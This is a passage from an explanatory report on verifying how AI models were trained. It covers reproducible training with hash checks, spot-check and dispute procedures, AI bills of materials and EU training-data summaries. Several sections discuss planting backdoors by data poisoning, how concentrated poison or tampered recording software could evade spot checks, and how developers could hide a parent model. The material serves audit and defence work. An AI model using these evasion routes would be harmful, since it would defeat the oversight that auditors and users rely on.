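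At each step, every GPU uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the cluster adds up the 48 results. In standard software, the order of addition depends on the cluster's layout. Gensyn used a fixed order instead, so one computer can process the 48 shares in turn, add the results in the same order and get the same total. When Gensyn added the same numbers on one device without matching the standard software's order, the totals differed by about one part in 100 billion.

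After every training step, the cluster computed a hash of the data, the weights, the proposed weight changes and the optimizer state (running averages that guide training). It also saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments. Each restart repeated some steps, and Gensyn confirmed that their hashes matched the originals. It has released the data, the checkpoints, the training code and an audit program that runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

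### What repeatability cost

The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. Gensyn measured how fast the same 48 GPUs could train the same design in other ways, and the last two columns below are derived from those speeds.

| Method | Tokens per second | Days for 400 billion tokens | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, the usual training software, in 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 4 | – |
| RepOps in 8-bit, no hashing | 217,500 | 21 | 5.2 times |
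| RepOps in 8-bit, a hash at every step (the released run) | 169,400 | 27 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps in 16-bit, no hashing | 129,100 | 36 | 8.8 times |

Gensyn's summary puts the slowdown at about five times, excluding hashing. Hashing takes about six seconds a step because the software first copies everything off the GPUs. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of that delay by hashing on the GPUs instead.

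The slowdown could be worse on a cluster with faster connections between machines, because Gensyn's slow connections held back ordinary PyTorch more than RepOps. On a single machine, where those connections don't matter, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast as the 8-bit version of RepOps. If the slowdown factors of 5.2 and 6.7 applied to Olmo 3's larger model, its $2.75 million pretraining run would have cost between $14 million and $18 million.

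Gensyn also gave up some quality to make the run repeatable. Training in 8-bit was unstable at first, and the engineers had to redesign how the software scales the numbers. By the end, the training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a comparison run in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, a gap of roughly 22% in perplexity, presumably in PyTorch's favour.

Open-1B is a weak model even for its size. It averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for Ai2's similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, it scores 25.9%, and guessing would score about 25%. Nobody needs to audit this particular model for dangerous abilities, so its value is in demonstrating the method.

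The demonstration covers pretraining only. Gensyn has not released an assistant version, and much of what auditors want to explain, such as R1's political answers, may come from post-training. Supervised fine-tuning should be manageable. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of RepOps fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights in a little over twice the usual time. Reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model writes its own training examples during training. The auditor's machine would have to reproduce every answer exactly, along with every score from a reward model or a test program.

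### Checking the run piece by piece

Hardly anyone could recompute the whole run alone. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for all of them. Gensyn therefore proposes that many people each check a few steps and pool their results.

Suppose auditors check 1% of the steps, chosen at random. If Gensyn had secretly used different data in one step, they would catch it 1% of the time. If it had altered k steps scattered through the run,

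chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − 0.99^k

With 10 altered steps that is about 10%, and with 250 it is about 92%.

A developer may be able to plant a back door by altering a single training step. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. Together they held about 420,000 tokens, or 9% of the 4.7 million in a typical step of Open-1B's training. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents, so poison concentrated in one step might lose its effect during the rest of training, but nobody should rely on that. Auditors who checked 1% of the steps would miss the altered one 99% of the time, and they would have to check 95% of the steps to have a 95% chance of catching it.

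It makes more sense for auditors to check the whole 100-step interval between two checkpoints than a single step. To check step 4,250, an auditor needs the exact state of the model after step 4,249, but the nearest earlier checkpoint is at step 4,200, so they have to replay the steps in between. Replaying a whole interval would take an H100 about a day. If the result matches the next checkpoint, all 100 steps are sound, and if it doesn't, the hashes show the first step that differs. There are about 810 intervals, so 810 volunteers with one H100 each could check the run in roughly a day. Home graphics cards would take longer.

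Volunteers could make mistakes or lie about their results. Arun and colleagues, whose team includes several of the people behind Open-1B, designed a procedure called Verde that settles, with little computation, disputes between parties who claim different results for the same training run. They meant it for customers who pay strangers to train a model.

1. Both send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.

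2. Both rerun that stretch with more frequent hashes, and repeat this until they reach the first step on which they disagree.

3. Both send hashes of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first that differs.

4. The referee checks that one operation, recomputing it if necessary, and rejects the party that got it wrong.

If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each stage, each reruns less than 6% of the training. The referee does perhaps a hundredth of the work of running the model. The procedure gives the right answer if at least one party is honest. It can't help with an interval that no honest person has checked, because there is no disagreement to settle.

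Thompson's argument also applies to the audit software, which depends on RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If someone had altered RepOps so that it changed training in the same way on every machine, every replay would still match the published hashes. If outsiders get RepOps only in compiled form, they face the same difficulty as Debian's developers did with firmware. Wheeler's answer would work here too. A programmer outside Gensyn could write a second library that follows the same rules for order and rounding, and check whether it gives the same hashes. The report on Open-1B explains most of those rules, but matching every operation exactly would be much easier with the source code.

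Gensyn has a commercial interest in training runs that outsiders can check. It runs a network to which people contribute computing power for AI, and it needs a way to verify work done by strangers. In December 2025 it began selling a digital token to handle payments on the network. The company's own figures for cost and quality are unflattering, which makes them more credible.

### Certifying a run without publishing the data

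Open-1B's method needs public data, so it doesn't work for a model like DeepSeek-R1 or Nemotron 3 Super. Researchers have been trying for several years to verify training under looser conditions.

In proof of learning, proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and a verifier reruns the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. Since ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly, the verifier has to accept small differences. Other researchers soon found practical ways to fool the method. Proof of training data, from 2023, relies on the fact that, for a short time, a model predicts the text it was just trained on unusually well. The verifier tests each checkpoint on the data the developer says came just before it. This can show that the model was trained on the declared data, but a small amount of undeclared data can easily go unnoticed.

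Mathematical proofs of computation would give a much stronger guarantee, but they are far too slow. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as long as the computation itself. For a model with 125 million weights, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, take a cheaper approach, also published in September 2026. A recording program runs beside the training code on the developer's own machines and does the following at every step:

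1. It computes fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the step, and of the weights and optimizer state afterwards.

2. It derives a random number from those fingerprints and a secret. One time in a hundred, the number tells it to run the step again and compare the results.

3. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and discards the signing key, so nobody can rewrite the record later.

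The developer can't predict which steps the program will repeat, because the choice depends on fingerprints that already exist when it is made. The repeated step runs on the same machine as the original, so the arithmetic only has to be consistent on that machine and the developer doesn't need anything like RepOps. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

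Outsiders receive the record without the data. Someone who has a particular text can check whether any long enough run of its tokens appears among the data fingerprints. A company with private data could use this check to support a claim that its model never trained on certain text, such as the questions in a coding test. A partial release such as NVIDIA's would not allow this. The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

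The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the developer's machines, most importantly that the developer can't forge or alter the recording program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make tampering difficult, but they call this an engineering assumption, and a company with skilled staff and full control of the hardware would have every opportunity to tamper with it. They describe their protection against changes to the surrounding Python software as "best-effort". A stricter version would use cryptographic proofs for the recording program itself, but would run somewhat slower. The method also takes the starting weights as given, so if a developer fine-tunes a model that already has a hidden behaviour, the record will still be valid.

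Liu and Sharma report that they detect nearly all tampering that involves enough data to plant a back door, but their tests spread the altered text evenly over the run. If the developer put it all in one step, the program would have a 1% chance of repeating that step, the same as in the Open-1B example. Outsiders can check more steps of Open-1B whenever they like, but with Training Witnesses the developer fixes the checking rate before training, and nobody without the data can check more steps later.

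The weights' fingerprint can also miss changes, because it is a much smaller summary of the weights. Any change it misses has to alter many weights at once, so a spot check is more likely to find it. Liu and Sharma tried to make such changes to a model with 100 million weights, and detected every one that meaningfully changed what the model wrote. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own design, and other attackers may do better.

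### What an exact match proves

If people recompute every step of Open-1B and the hashes match, they know that the published data, in the published order, with the published code and settings, produced the published weights. This answers one of the four audit questions, whether the developer built the model as it says. It also makes searches of the data more useful, because if an auditor doesn't find something in the published data, it wasn't in a secret extra dataset either.

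Replaying the run doesn't show that the data is harmless. Gensyn used its four collections largely as it found them, applying a few simple filters and removing no further duplicates. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned web pages in one of them, Gensyn would have trained on those pages unknowingly, and every replay would reproduce the back door exactly, just as every rebuild of xz would have reproduced its back door. Levsen makes the same point about Debian, where insecure software is still insecure even if anyone can rebuild it. The replay also starts from the collections as Gensyn published them, so it can't confirm what the original compilers say they filtered out.

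A match also doesn't show who wrote the training text. If another model wrote some of it, auditors would still need to know which one, because the new model may have picked up that model's traits.

Exact repetition could help most in explaining why a model does something. If researchers remove a suspicious document from Olmo 3's training data and retrain, they can't be sure whether a change in the model comes from the missing document or from ordinary variation between runs. With Open-1B, they could start from the last checkpoint before the document appears, replace the document with a harmless one of the same length so that later windows stay in place, and continue training. Any difference in the finished model would then come from the swap. But a tiny change can grow over thousands of steps in ways unrelated to what the document said, so the researchers would also need to swap random documents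 and see how much those runs differ.

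## The G7 list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

Most developers don't publish enough for anyone to replay a training run, as people can with Open-1B. Publishing a list of ingredients requires much less of them. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries set out what such a list should contain for an AI system, modelling it on the software bill of materials (SBOM).

### What an SBOM does for ordinary software

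In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. Anyone who could get a program to record a specially worded line of text, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the machine run their code. The Log4j project soon published a corrected version, but companies then had to find out which of their programs contained the library. Many included it only because another library they used depended on it.

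An SBOM gives each component's name, version, licence and identifier, and records which components depend on which others. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) explains that an organisation with SBOMs could search them for the affected Log4j versions and first patch the programs that use them. The paper gives this as the reason for having SBOMs, but does not measure how much time they save.

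Few software projects publish an SBOM. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 code repositories, nearly all of them popular, and found SBOMs made for security or legal purposes in 152, or 0.56%. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1.4 million releases on Maven Central, the main site for sharing Java libraries, and found SBOMs with 0.5% of them. The number rose from 17 releases in 2021 to 3,306 in the first eight months of 2024, but that was only 1.9% of the releases sampled from 2024. These counts miss SBOMs that companies give to customers privately.

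The lists that do exist are often incomplete. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can generate an SBOM for a project automatically. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) collected these for 10,000 popular projects and compared them with the seven fields that the US government set as a minimum in 2021. None met the minimum, because none named the components' suppliers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports the same omission in three other tools.

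Missing version numbers would do more harm in a search for Log4j. Only 41.4% of the Java projects' lists and 29.9% of the Python projects' lists gave a version for every library the project used directly. When a library has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out everything that library depends on, so a program could contain Log4j without its list showing it. It is also hard to correct one tool's list with another's. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that tools agreed on which packages a program contained as little as 8% to 13% of the time, depending on the language.

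In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from the CAISI that tested DeepSeek's models) and 17 partner agencies replaced the 2021 minimum. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields, including a hash of each component and a digital signature by whoever wrote the list. Two of its other changes matter for AI:

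- The list should cover indirect components at every depth. If a flawed component isn't on the list, the reader should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them.
- An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 version did not separate the two.

The agencies present these as expectations and create no new legal requirement. They also let authors leave out files that aren't code, which could be read to exclude a model's weights and training data. They refer readers to the G7 list for what an AI system might need beyond the 17 fields.

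### Seven groups, fifty elements

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published its notice of the G7 list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, on 13 May 2026, about two weeks before the G7's digital ministers approved their labels for open models. Italy's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies led the negotiations, which built on a shared G7 vision that BSI, the German agency, published in June 2025. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group intends the list to supplement an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system also contains ordinary software.

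| Group | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, date, format, signature and the tool that made it |
| System | 9 | The whole product: its components, how data moves through it and what it is for |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, design, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, contents, origin and licence |
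| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and figures such as uptime |

The list is voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts it with US law, which already requires an SBOM for medical devices that connect to networks, and with the European Union's binding disclosure rules.

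Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, thinks the G7 chose the wrong title. He told CyberScoop that "these aren't the minimum elements" because nobody has to supply them (*Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*). In June, he and a colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, argued in *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) that a minimum should consist of clearly defined fields that everybody can fill in the same way. They consider some of the G7's fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for that. Dmitry Raidman, whose company makes tools for writing these lists, was more positive and told CyberScoop that the G7 had covered 80% to 90% of what was needed.

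None of the fifty elements is dedicated to training code, checkpoints or reward models. A developer could mention them under other headings, since the licence element can state whether a model has "open training" and several elements accept links to documentation. But a developer can fill in every element without revealing whether the training code is public, or whether checkpoints exist that an auditor could use to find out when a behaviour appeared in training.

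### The list filled in for two releases

The tables below fill in the model and dataset elements for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with a detailed paper, and for the larger reasoning model in Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 family. "Unknown" and "link" mark the elements for which the G7 text explicitly allows that answer.

| Model element | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Name | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights |
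| Identifier | Its address on Hugging Face | Its address on Hugging Face |
| Version (unknown) | The original, not R1-0528 | 3, not 3.1 |
| Timestamp | January 2025 | November 2025 |
| Producer | DeepSeek | Ai2 |
| Description, including lineage | Trained from V3-Base, mostly on answers from an unreleased intermediate model | Trained from Ai2's own base model, partly on text by other companies' models |
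| Hash value (unknown) | Anyone can compute it from the weights | Anyone can compute it from the weights |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256, for example | SHA-256, for example |
| Properties | 671 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Input and output | Text | Text |
| Training properties (link) | A paper describing four post-training stages | A paper, with code for every stage |
| Licence (link) | Permissive | Permissive |
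| External references (link) | Preprint and *Nature* paper | Paper, code, data, logs and checkpoints |

| Dataset element | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None published for most sets | A name for each stage's collection |
| Description | Used for pretraining and post-training; private | Used for pretraining and post-training; public |
| Content | Web pages and e-books, then questions on mathematics, code, science and logic | Web pages, code, academic PDFs and Wikipedia, then post-training examples |
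| Identifier (link) | None for the withheld sets | Download addresses |
| Hash | Only DeepSeek could compute it | Anyone can compute it |
| Provenance | A general account that names no sites or books | Sources, filters, and the models that wrote synthetic text |
| Statistical properties | 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and the sizes of some later sets | Sizes at every stage, and anyone can measure more |
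| Sensitivity | Only DeepSeek could check | Anyone can search for private or copyrighted text |
| Dependency relationship | Some examples reused from V3 | The larger pools and the filtering code |
| Licence (link) | None, because the data isn't public | Users must credit the source |

DeepSeek can fill in all thirteen model elements without releasing anything more, and it can give some kind of answer for about half of the dataset elements. Counting completed elements would therefore make the two releases look more alike than they are. Links make this worse, because the G7 text suggests linking to a model's description page for training properties "if such information is present", so a developer with no paper could link to a page with one sentence about training.

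The G7 text gives no instruction for a dataset element that a developer can't or won't fill in. It mentions "unknown" for only four elements, none of them about data. CISA's July rule fills this gap if developers also apply it to the AI elements. Most of R1's data would then be marked "withheld". Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so those fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would similarly keep the fields and have each gap recorded as a "known unknown", which they think could help shift norms towards openness, especially if governments and customers also press for it.

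### What model pages already supply

Developers usually describe a model on its web page, and these pages show how much of such a list they could produce today. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the pages of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads through a generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator compiles the information on each page into an AI bill of materials and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

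The required fields, such as the format version, were always present because the generator fills them in itself. The fields that depend on the developer were much emptier:

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training or design settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

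Developers who link a paper are more careful. About 65% of their models name a dataset, against 35% of the others.

Some of these figures probably understate what the model pages contain. The generator found no statement of intended use and no training information for any of the 97,940 models. Many model pages discuss both, so the software must have missed them, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction method may have affected the results. The scores are also a poor guide to quality. Many of the 269 models that tied for first place were compressed copies of well-known models, repackaged and uploaded by other people.

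The generator writes its lists in CycloneDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats, along with SPDX. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the maintainers of both formats have been adding ways to record models, datasets, lineage and provenance, but developers have been slow to adopt them. SPDX gained sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0, but none of the 336 SPDX files that Novikov and colleagues collected in 2025 used that version.

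The G7 agencies left the format and encoding details to others. Two developers could therefore both follow the list and still record the same parent model differently, one as a link between two entries and the other in a descriptive sentence. A person could read either, but a program searching thousands of bills of materials might find only the link.

### A public dataset turns out to be poisoned

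The closest parallel to Log4Shell would be the discovery of a back door planted in one version of a public collection of web text. Anyone who runs AI models would then want to search their lists for that collection.

For Olmo 3, the search could succeed if the provenance entry in Ai2's list names the sources and their versions in a form that a program can match. If the list names only Ai2's own mixture and links to the paper, a search for the poisoned collection finds nothing. After a match, anyone can search the published data to see whether the bad documents survived Ai2's filters.

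For R1 the entry would read "web pages and e-books", and users would learn nothing from it. CISA wants readers of a complete SBOM to be able to conclude that an unlisted component is absent, but users could not conclude from R1's list that the poisoned collection was not used. The same is true of 59,398 of the models that Erfan and colleagues examined, since their lists name no dataset.

For developers who won't publish their sources, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers use contracts to require suppliers to keep records of their data and models and to answer questions about particular ones. A customer could then ask DeepSeek whether it had trained on the poisoned collection, and DeepSeek could reply without revealing anything else. The customer would have to take its word, although a false answer under contract could have legal consequences. The US Congress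 did something comparable in 2022, when it required government contractors to certify that they don't use certain parts from three Chinese companies. But the US government has been moving away from such demands, and in January 2026 it withdrew the rules that required its software suppliers to attest to their own security practices.

A company that finds Log4j can install the corrected version, but a confirmed match with a poisoned dataset takes more work to resolve. The company has to test whether the back door survived post-training, which varies between experiments, and then either wait for the developer to retrain the model or switch to another one.

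The G7 agencies acknowledge that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" for better security along the supply chain, and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. An SBOM entry for Log4j was useful because a public database gave the affected versions an identifier that scanners could match. A warning about a dataset would have to identify the dataset just as precisely.

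### A parent model turns out to have a hidden trait

The list is most useful for tracing models built on a flawed one. Suppose thousands of developers have built on an open-weight model, and auditors find that it favours one company's products. The G7's description element covers a model's predecessors, including any used for fine-tuning or distillation, so users of a derived model could search for the parent's name. Developers can supply this information without releasing data or code, and it reveals few secrets.

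The element's coverage of distillation matters because a trait can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. Each of DeepSeek's six smaller R1 models was built from a Qwen or Llama model, which supplied the starting weights, and from R1, which generated the training examples. A record of only the starting weights would omit R1. The dataset elements also help, since the provenance entry should cover how a developer made any synthetic data. Developers could naturally record there which model wrote the text and what instructions it was given, although the G7 text doesn't specifically call for the instructions.

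Several things could still go wrong with the search:

- The G7 puts lineage in the same element as capabilities, limitations and software dependencies, in what will usually be a paragraph of prose. Friedman and Leiserson give lineage a field of its own.

- Names are unreliable, because developers reuse and shorten them. The parent's hash would identify it exactly, but the G7 asks only for the hash of the model on the list.

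- A list that names only the immediate parents works only if each parent has its own list. Olmo 3 Instruct's known ancestry goes back as many as eight steps. If one developer in the chain leaves the lineage blank, everything behind it disappears, just as GitHub's tool drops whatever lies behind a library with no version number.

- Some parents are private. DeepSeek could name the unreleased model that wrote most of R1's fine-tuning examples, but nobody outside could discover a hidden trait in it, so nobody would ever issue a warning.

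As with a poisoned dataset, a user who finds the parent model knows which model to test, but still has to test it to learn whether the trait was passed on. The user knows what to look for, so the task is much easier than the AuditBench investigator's.

### A developer used data that it did not declare

Nothing in the G7 document would reveal that a developer had trained on another company's outputs, or on the answers to a benchmark, and left them off its list. The developer writes the entries, so readers of the list cannot tell an omitted dataset from one that was never used.

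Completing the list for R1 would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's outputs but might have narrowed it. The list covers every dataset used in the model's life cycle, so DeepSeek would have had to describe where R1's non-reasoning examples came from or state that it was withholding the information.

A written claim also provides evidence if an employee later reveals the undeclared data, because customers and regulators can point to an entry that was false when the company signed it. Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and laws against false claims already punish this, provided the requirement was clear enough. The threat of punishment works best on companies with customers in countries whose courts can reach them, and it does little to deter someone who uploads a model anonymously.

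### Checking a claim with hashes and signatures

A developer can commit to a dataset without publishing it by putting a hash of the data on the list. If a court or an auditor bound to secrecy later gets access to the data, they can compute the hash again. A match shows that the data hasn't changed since the developer published the list.

A single hash has the drawback that an auditor needs the entire dataset to check it, and Friedman and Leiserson warn that hashes are awkward for very large or constantly changing collections. A hash tree, which software developers already use for similar purposes, gets round the first difficulty. For a dataset of four documents A, B, C and D, with h as the hash function:

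1. Compute h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D).

2. Join the results in pairs and hash again, to get P = h(h(A), h(B)) and Q = h(h(C), h(D)).

3. Publish only the top hash, T = h(P, Q).

To prove that C was in the dataset, the developer reveals C, h(D) and P. The auditor computes h(C), then Q, then T, and compares T with the published value. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a dataset of 1.26 billion documents, as in Olmo 3, needs 31 hashes per proof. An auditor could therefore pick a few thousand positions at random and demand those documents, and the developer couldn't substitute cleaner ones.

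This would be a reasonable way to inspect private data, but it has the weaknesses of any random sample. It also can't show that the developer trained on that data. Showing that requires replaying the training or checking certified training records. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that work towards such proof by producing the bill of materials during training. AIBoMGen signs a list containing hashes of the datasets as the model trains, and AICert uses security hardware to link the dataset hashes and settings to the finished model.

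CISA says a digital signature on the list assures the recipient that the named author signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show that the entries are true. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as outside the scope of its minimum elements, and suggests that organisations look for unlisted components by analysing the compiled program. This works for software because a program that includes Log4j usually contains recognisable pieces of it. A model's weights contain no recognisable pieces of a dataset, apart from occasional passages the model has memorised. Another model's influence is easier to detect than a dataset's.

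### Inferring lineage from behaviour

A fine-tuned model usually still gives many of the same outputs as its parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena use this to test statistically whether one model derives from another, without access to the weights. They give the suspected parent and child the same prompts and count how often their outputs agree. Because any two competent models agree fairly often, they also measure agreement between models known to be unrelated. If the suspected pair agrees significantly more often, they conclude that one derives from the other. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, of up to 4 billion weights, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90%.

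If the results carried over to a user who had no lineage records and ran this test after a warning about a parent model, 5 to 10 of every 100 models flagged would not be descendants of that parent, and the test would miss 10 to 20 of every 100 real descendants. That is accurate enough to decide which models to examine first, but not to accuse a developer of lying. Precision would fall if real descendants were rarer among the models tested than in those collections.

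*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a test that gives much stronger evidence when the parent is fully open. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so a model unrelated to a training run should not predict that run's later documents better than its earlier ones. If a suspect model shows a strong correlation of this kind, which would very rarely arise by chance, it probably descends from that run. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

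Both tests are designed to find models that began from another model's weights, so neither would settle whether R1 was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Two models can also agree because they were trained on similar text, and a developer who wants to hide a parent model could train the new model further to make its answers differ.

An auditor also needs a copy of the suspected parent model to run these tests. Anyone can download Qwen and check whether another model descends from it, but an auditor can't check for a parent that its developer never released. For the stronger test, the auditor also needs the parent's training data in its original order, for which the G7 list has no element. Olmo's data is public in that form, so anyone can use the stronger test to look for its undeclared descendants, but only Meta could do so for Llama and only Alibaba for Qwen.

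## The European Union's training-data summary and open-source exemption

The G7 list is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes one kind of disclosure compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, any developer that puts a new general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it gives the weights away. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office.

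### Duties that open-source developers keep

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, for the AI Office to see on request.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own products.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

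Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and need not appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

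In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains the exemption partly by citing the Act's preamble, which treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The Commission says providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

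The second explanation undermines the first, because an auditor could learn how the developer made the model from the technical documentation but not from the weights. The AI Office can still demand information about a smaller open model, but the developer may not have kept the documentation needed to answer.

### What counts as open source

Under the guidelines, a release has to meet three conditions to qualify for the exemption:

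- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence fails, and so does one that requires big companies to get a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. Developers may require credit, and may add proportionate safety restrictions.

- The developer can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It can sell optional support, but it can't offer the model only on its own website with advertisements, or demand personal data in exchange for access.

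- The weights, the architecture and information on using the model must be public. The last of these has to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and what people need to build it into a product.

The exemption doesn't require developers to release training data or training code. A developer can therefore qualify by releasing only the weights under a permissive licence, although that release would fail the Open Source AI Definition. Ai2 gets no more relief for publishing all of Olmo 3's data than it would for publishing only the weights, so the exemption gives developers no reason to release more.

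### What the summary must name

Developers have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but the level of detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer must name | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
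| Public datasets | Each "large" one, with a link | The others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Nothing | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The main ones, if already publicly known | The others |
| Web pages the developer collected | Its crawlers, and the top 10% of web domains | The kinds of site, the dates, and how the crawlers behaved |
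| Users' data | Nothing | Whether it used any, and which kinds of service supplied it |
| Text written by AI models | Each general-purpose model on the market that it used | Other models, including its own unreleased ones |
| Anything else, such as examples people wrote | Nothing | The sources and the data |

Developers don't have to disclose the mixture of their training data. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek-R1's base model (14.8 trillion) and Nemotron 3 Super (25 trillion) would both fall in the third range. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office replaced precise figures with these broad ranges.

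A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. If a developer trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens, more than 100 times the size of OLMo 2's whole post-training set (1.6 billion). The rule therefore tends to leave out post-training datasets, even though they can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goodfire, for example, traced Olmo's harmful compliance to individual preference pairs.

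The list of web domains has a similar weakness. Developers rank the domains by how much content they took from each and list the top 10%, so a company that had crawled 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so one that had crawled more than 20,000 domains would list only 1,000. The rule's scope caused some confusion when it appeared, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

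The list of domains covers only pages that the developer, or someone working for it, collected. Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that used only Common Crawl names the archive and lists no domains. If someone planted 250 poisoned documents on obscure websites, those sites would probably not appear on any list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular unlisted domain.

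The entry on AI-written text is the most useful one for an auditor because traits can pass between models. Developers also have to give some information about their own unreleased models, such as the one that wrote most of R1's fine-tuning examples. They don't have to include the instructions they gave the model. They can leave out models they used only to clean or enrich data, but it's unclear whether rewriting web pages, as Ai2 did for much of Olmo 3's midtraining text, counts as enriching data or writing new text.

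Someone who modifies another developer's model enough to become responsible for the result describes only the data they added and links to the original model's summary. As with the G7 list, readers can trace the training data back only until they reach a model without a summary.

Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected data for other purposes. Most writing about dangerous biology is legal, so a developer that says it removed such material need not mention the filter in its summary, even though this claim is among those safety auditors most want to check.

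### Reading the summaries as an auditor

The website *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* compares the answers from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are in the top size band for text, and Microsoft's Phi-4 models are in the middle band, whose upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. The site also lists the date of the newest data and the yes-or-no answers about each kind of source. An auditor can learn from these answers roughly how big the training set was and, for example, whether the developer trained on its users' conversations, but not how much those conversations contributed.

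The summary for a fully open model, such as the Swiss Apertus, is mainly a guide to data that people can download and search. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus version 1.5 and was last updated in July.

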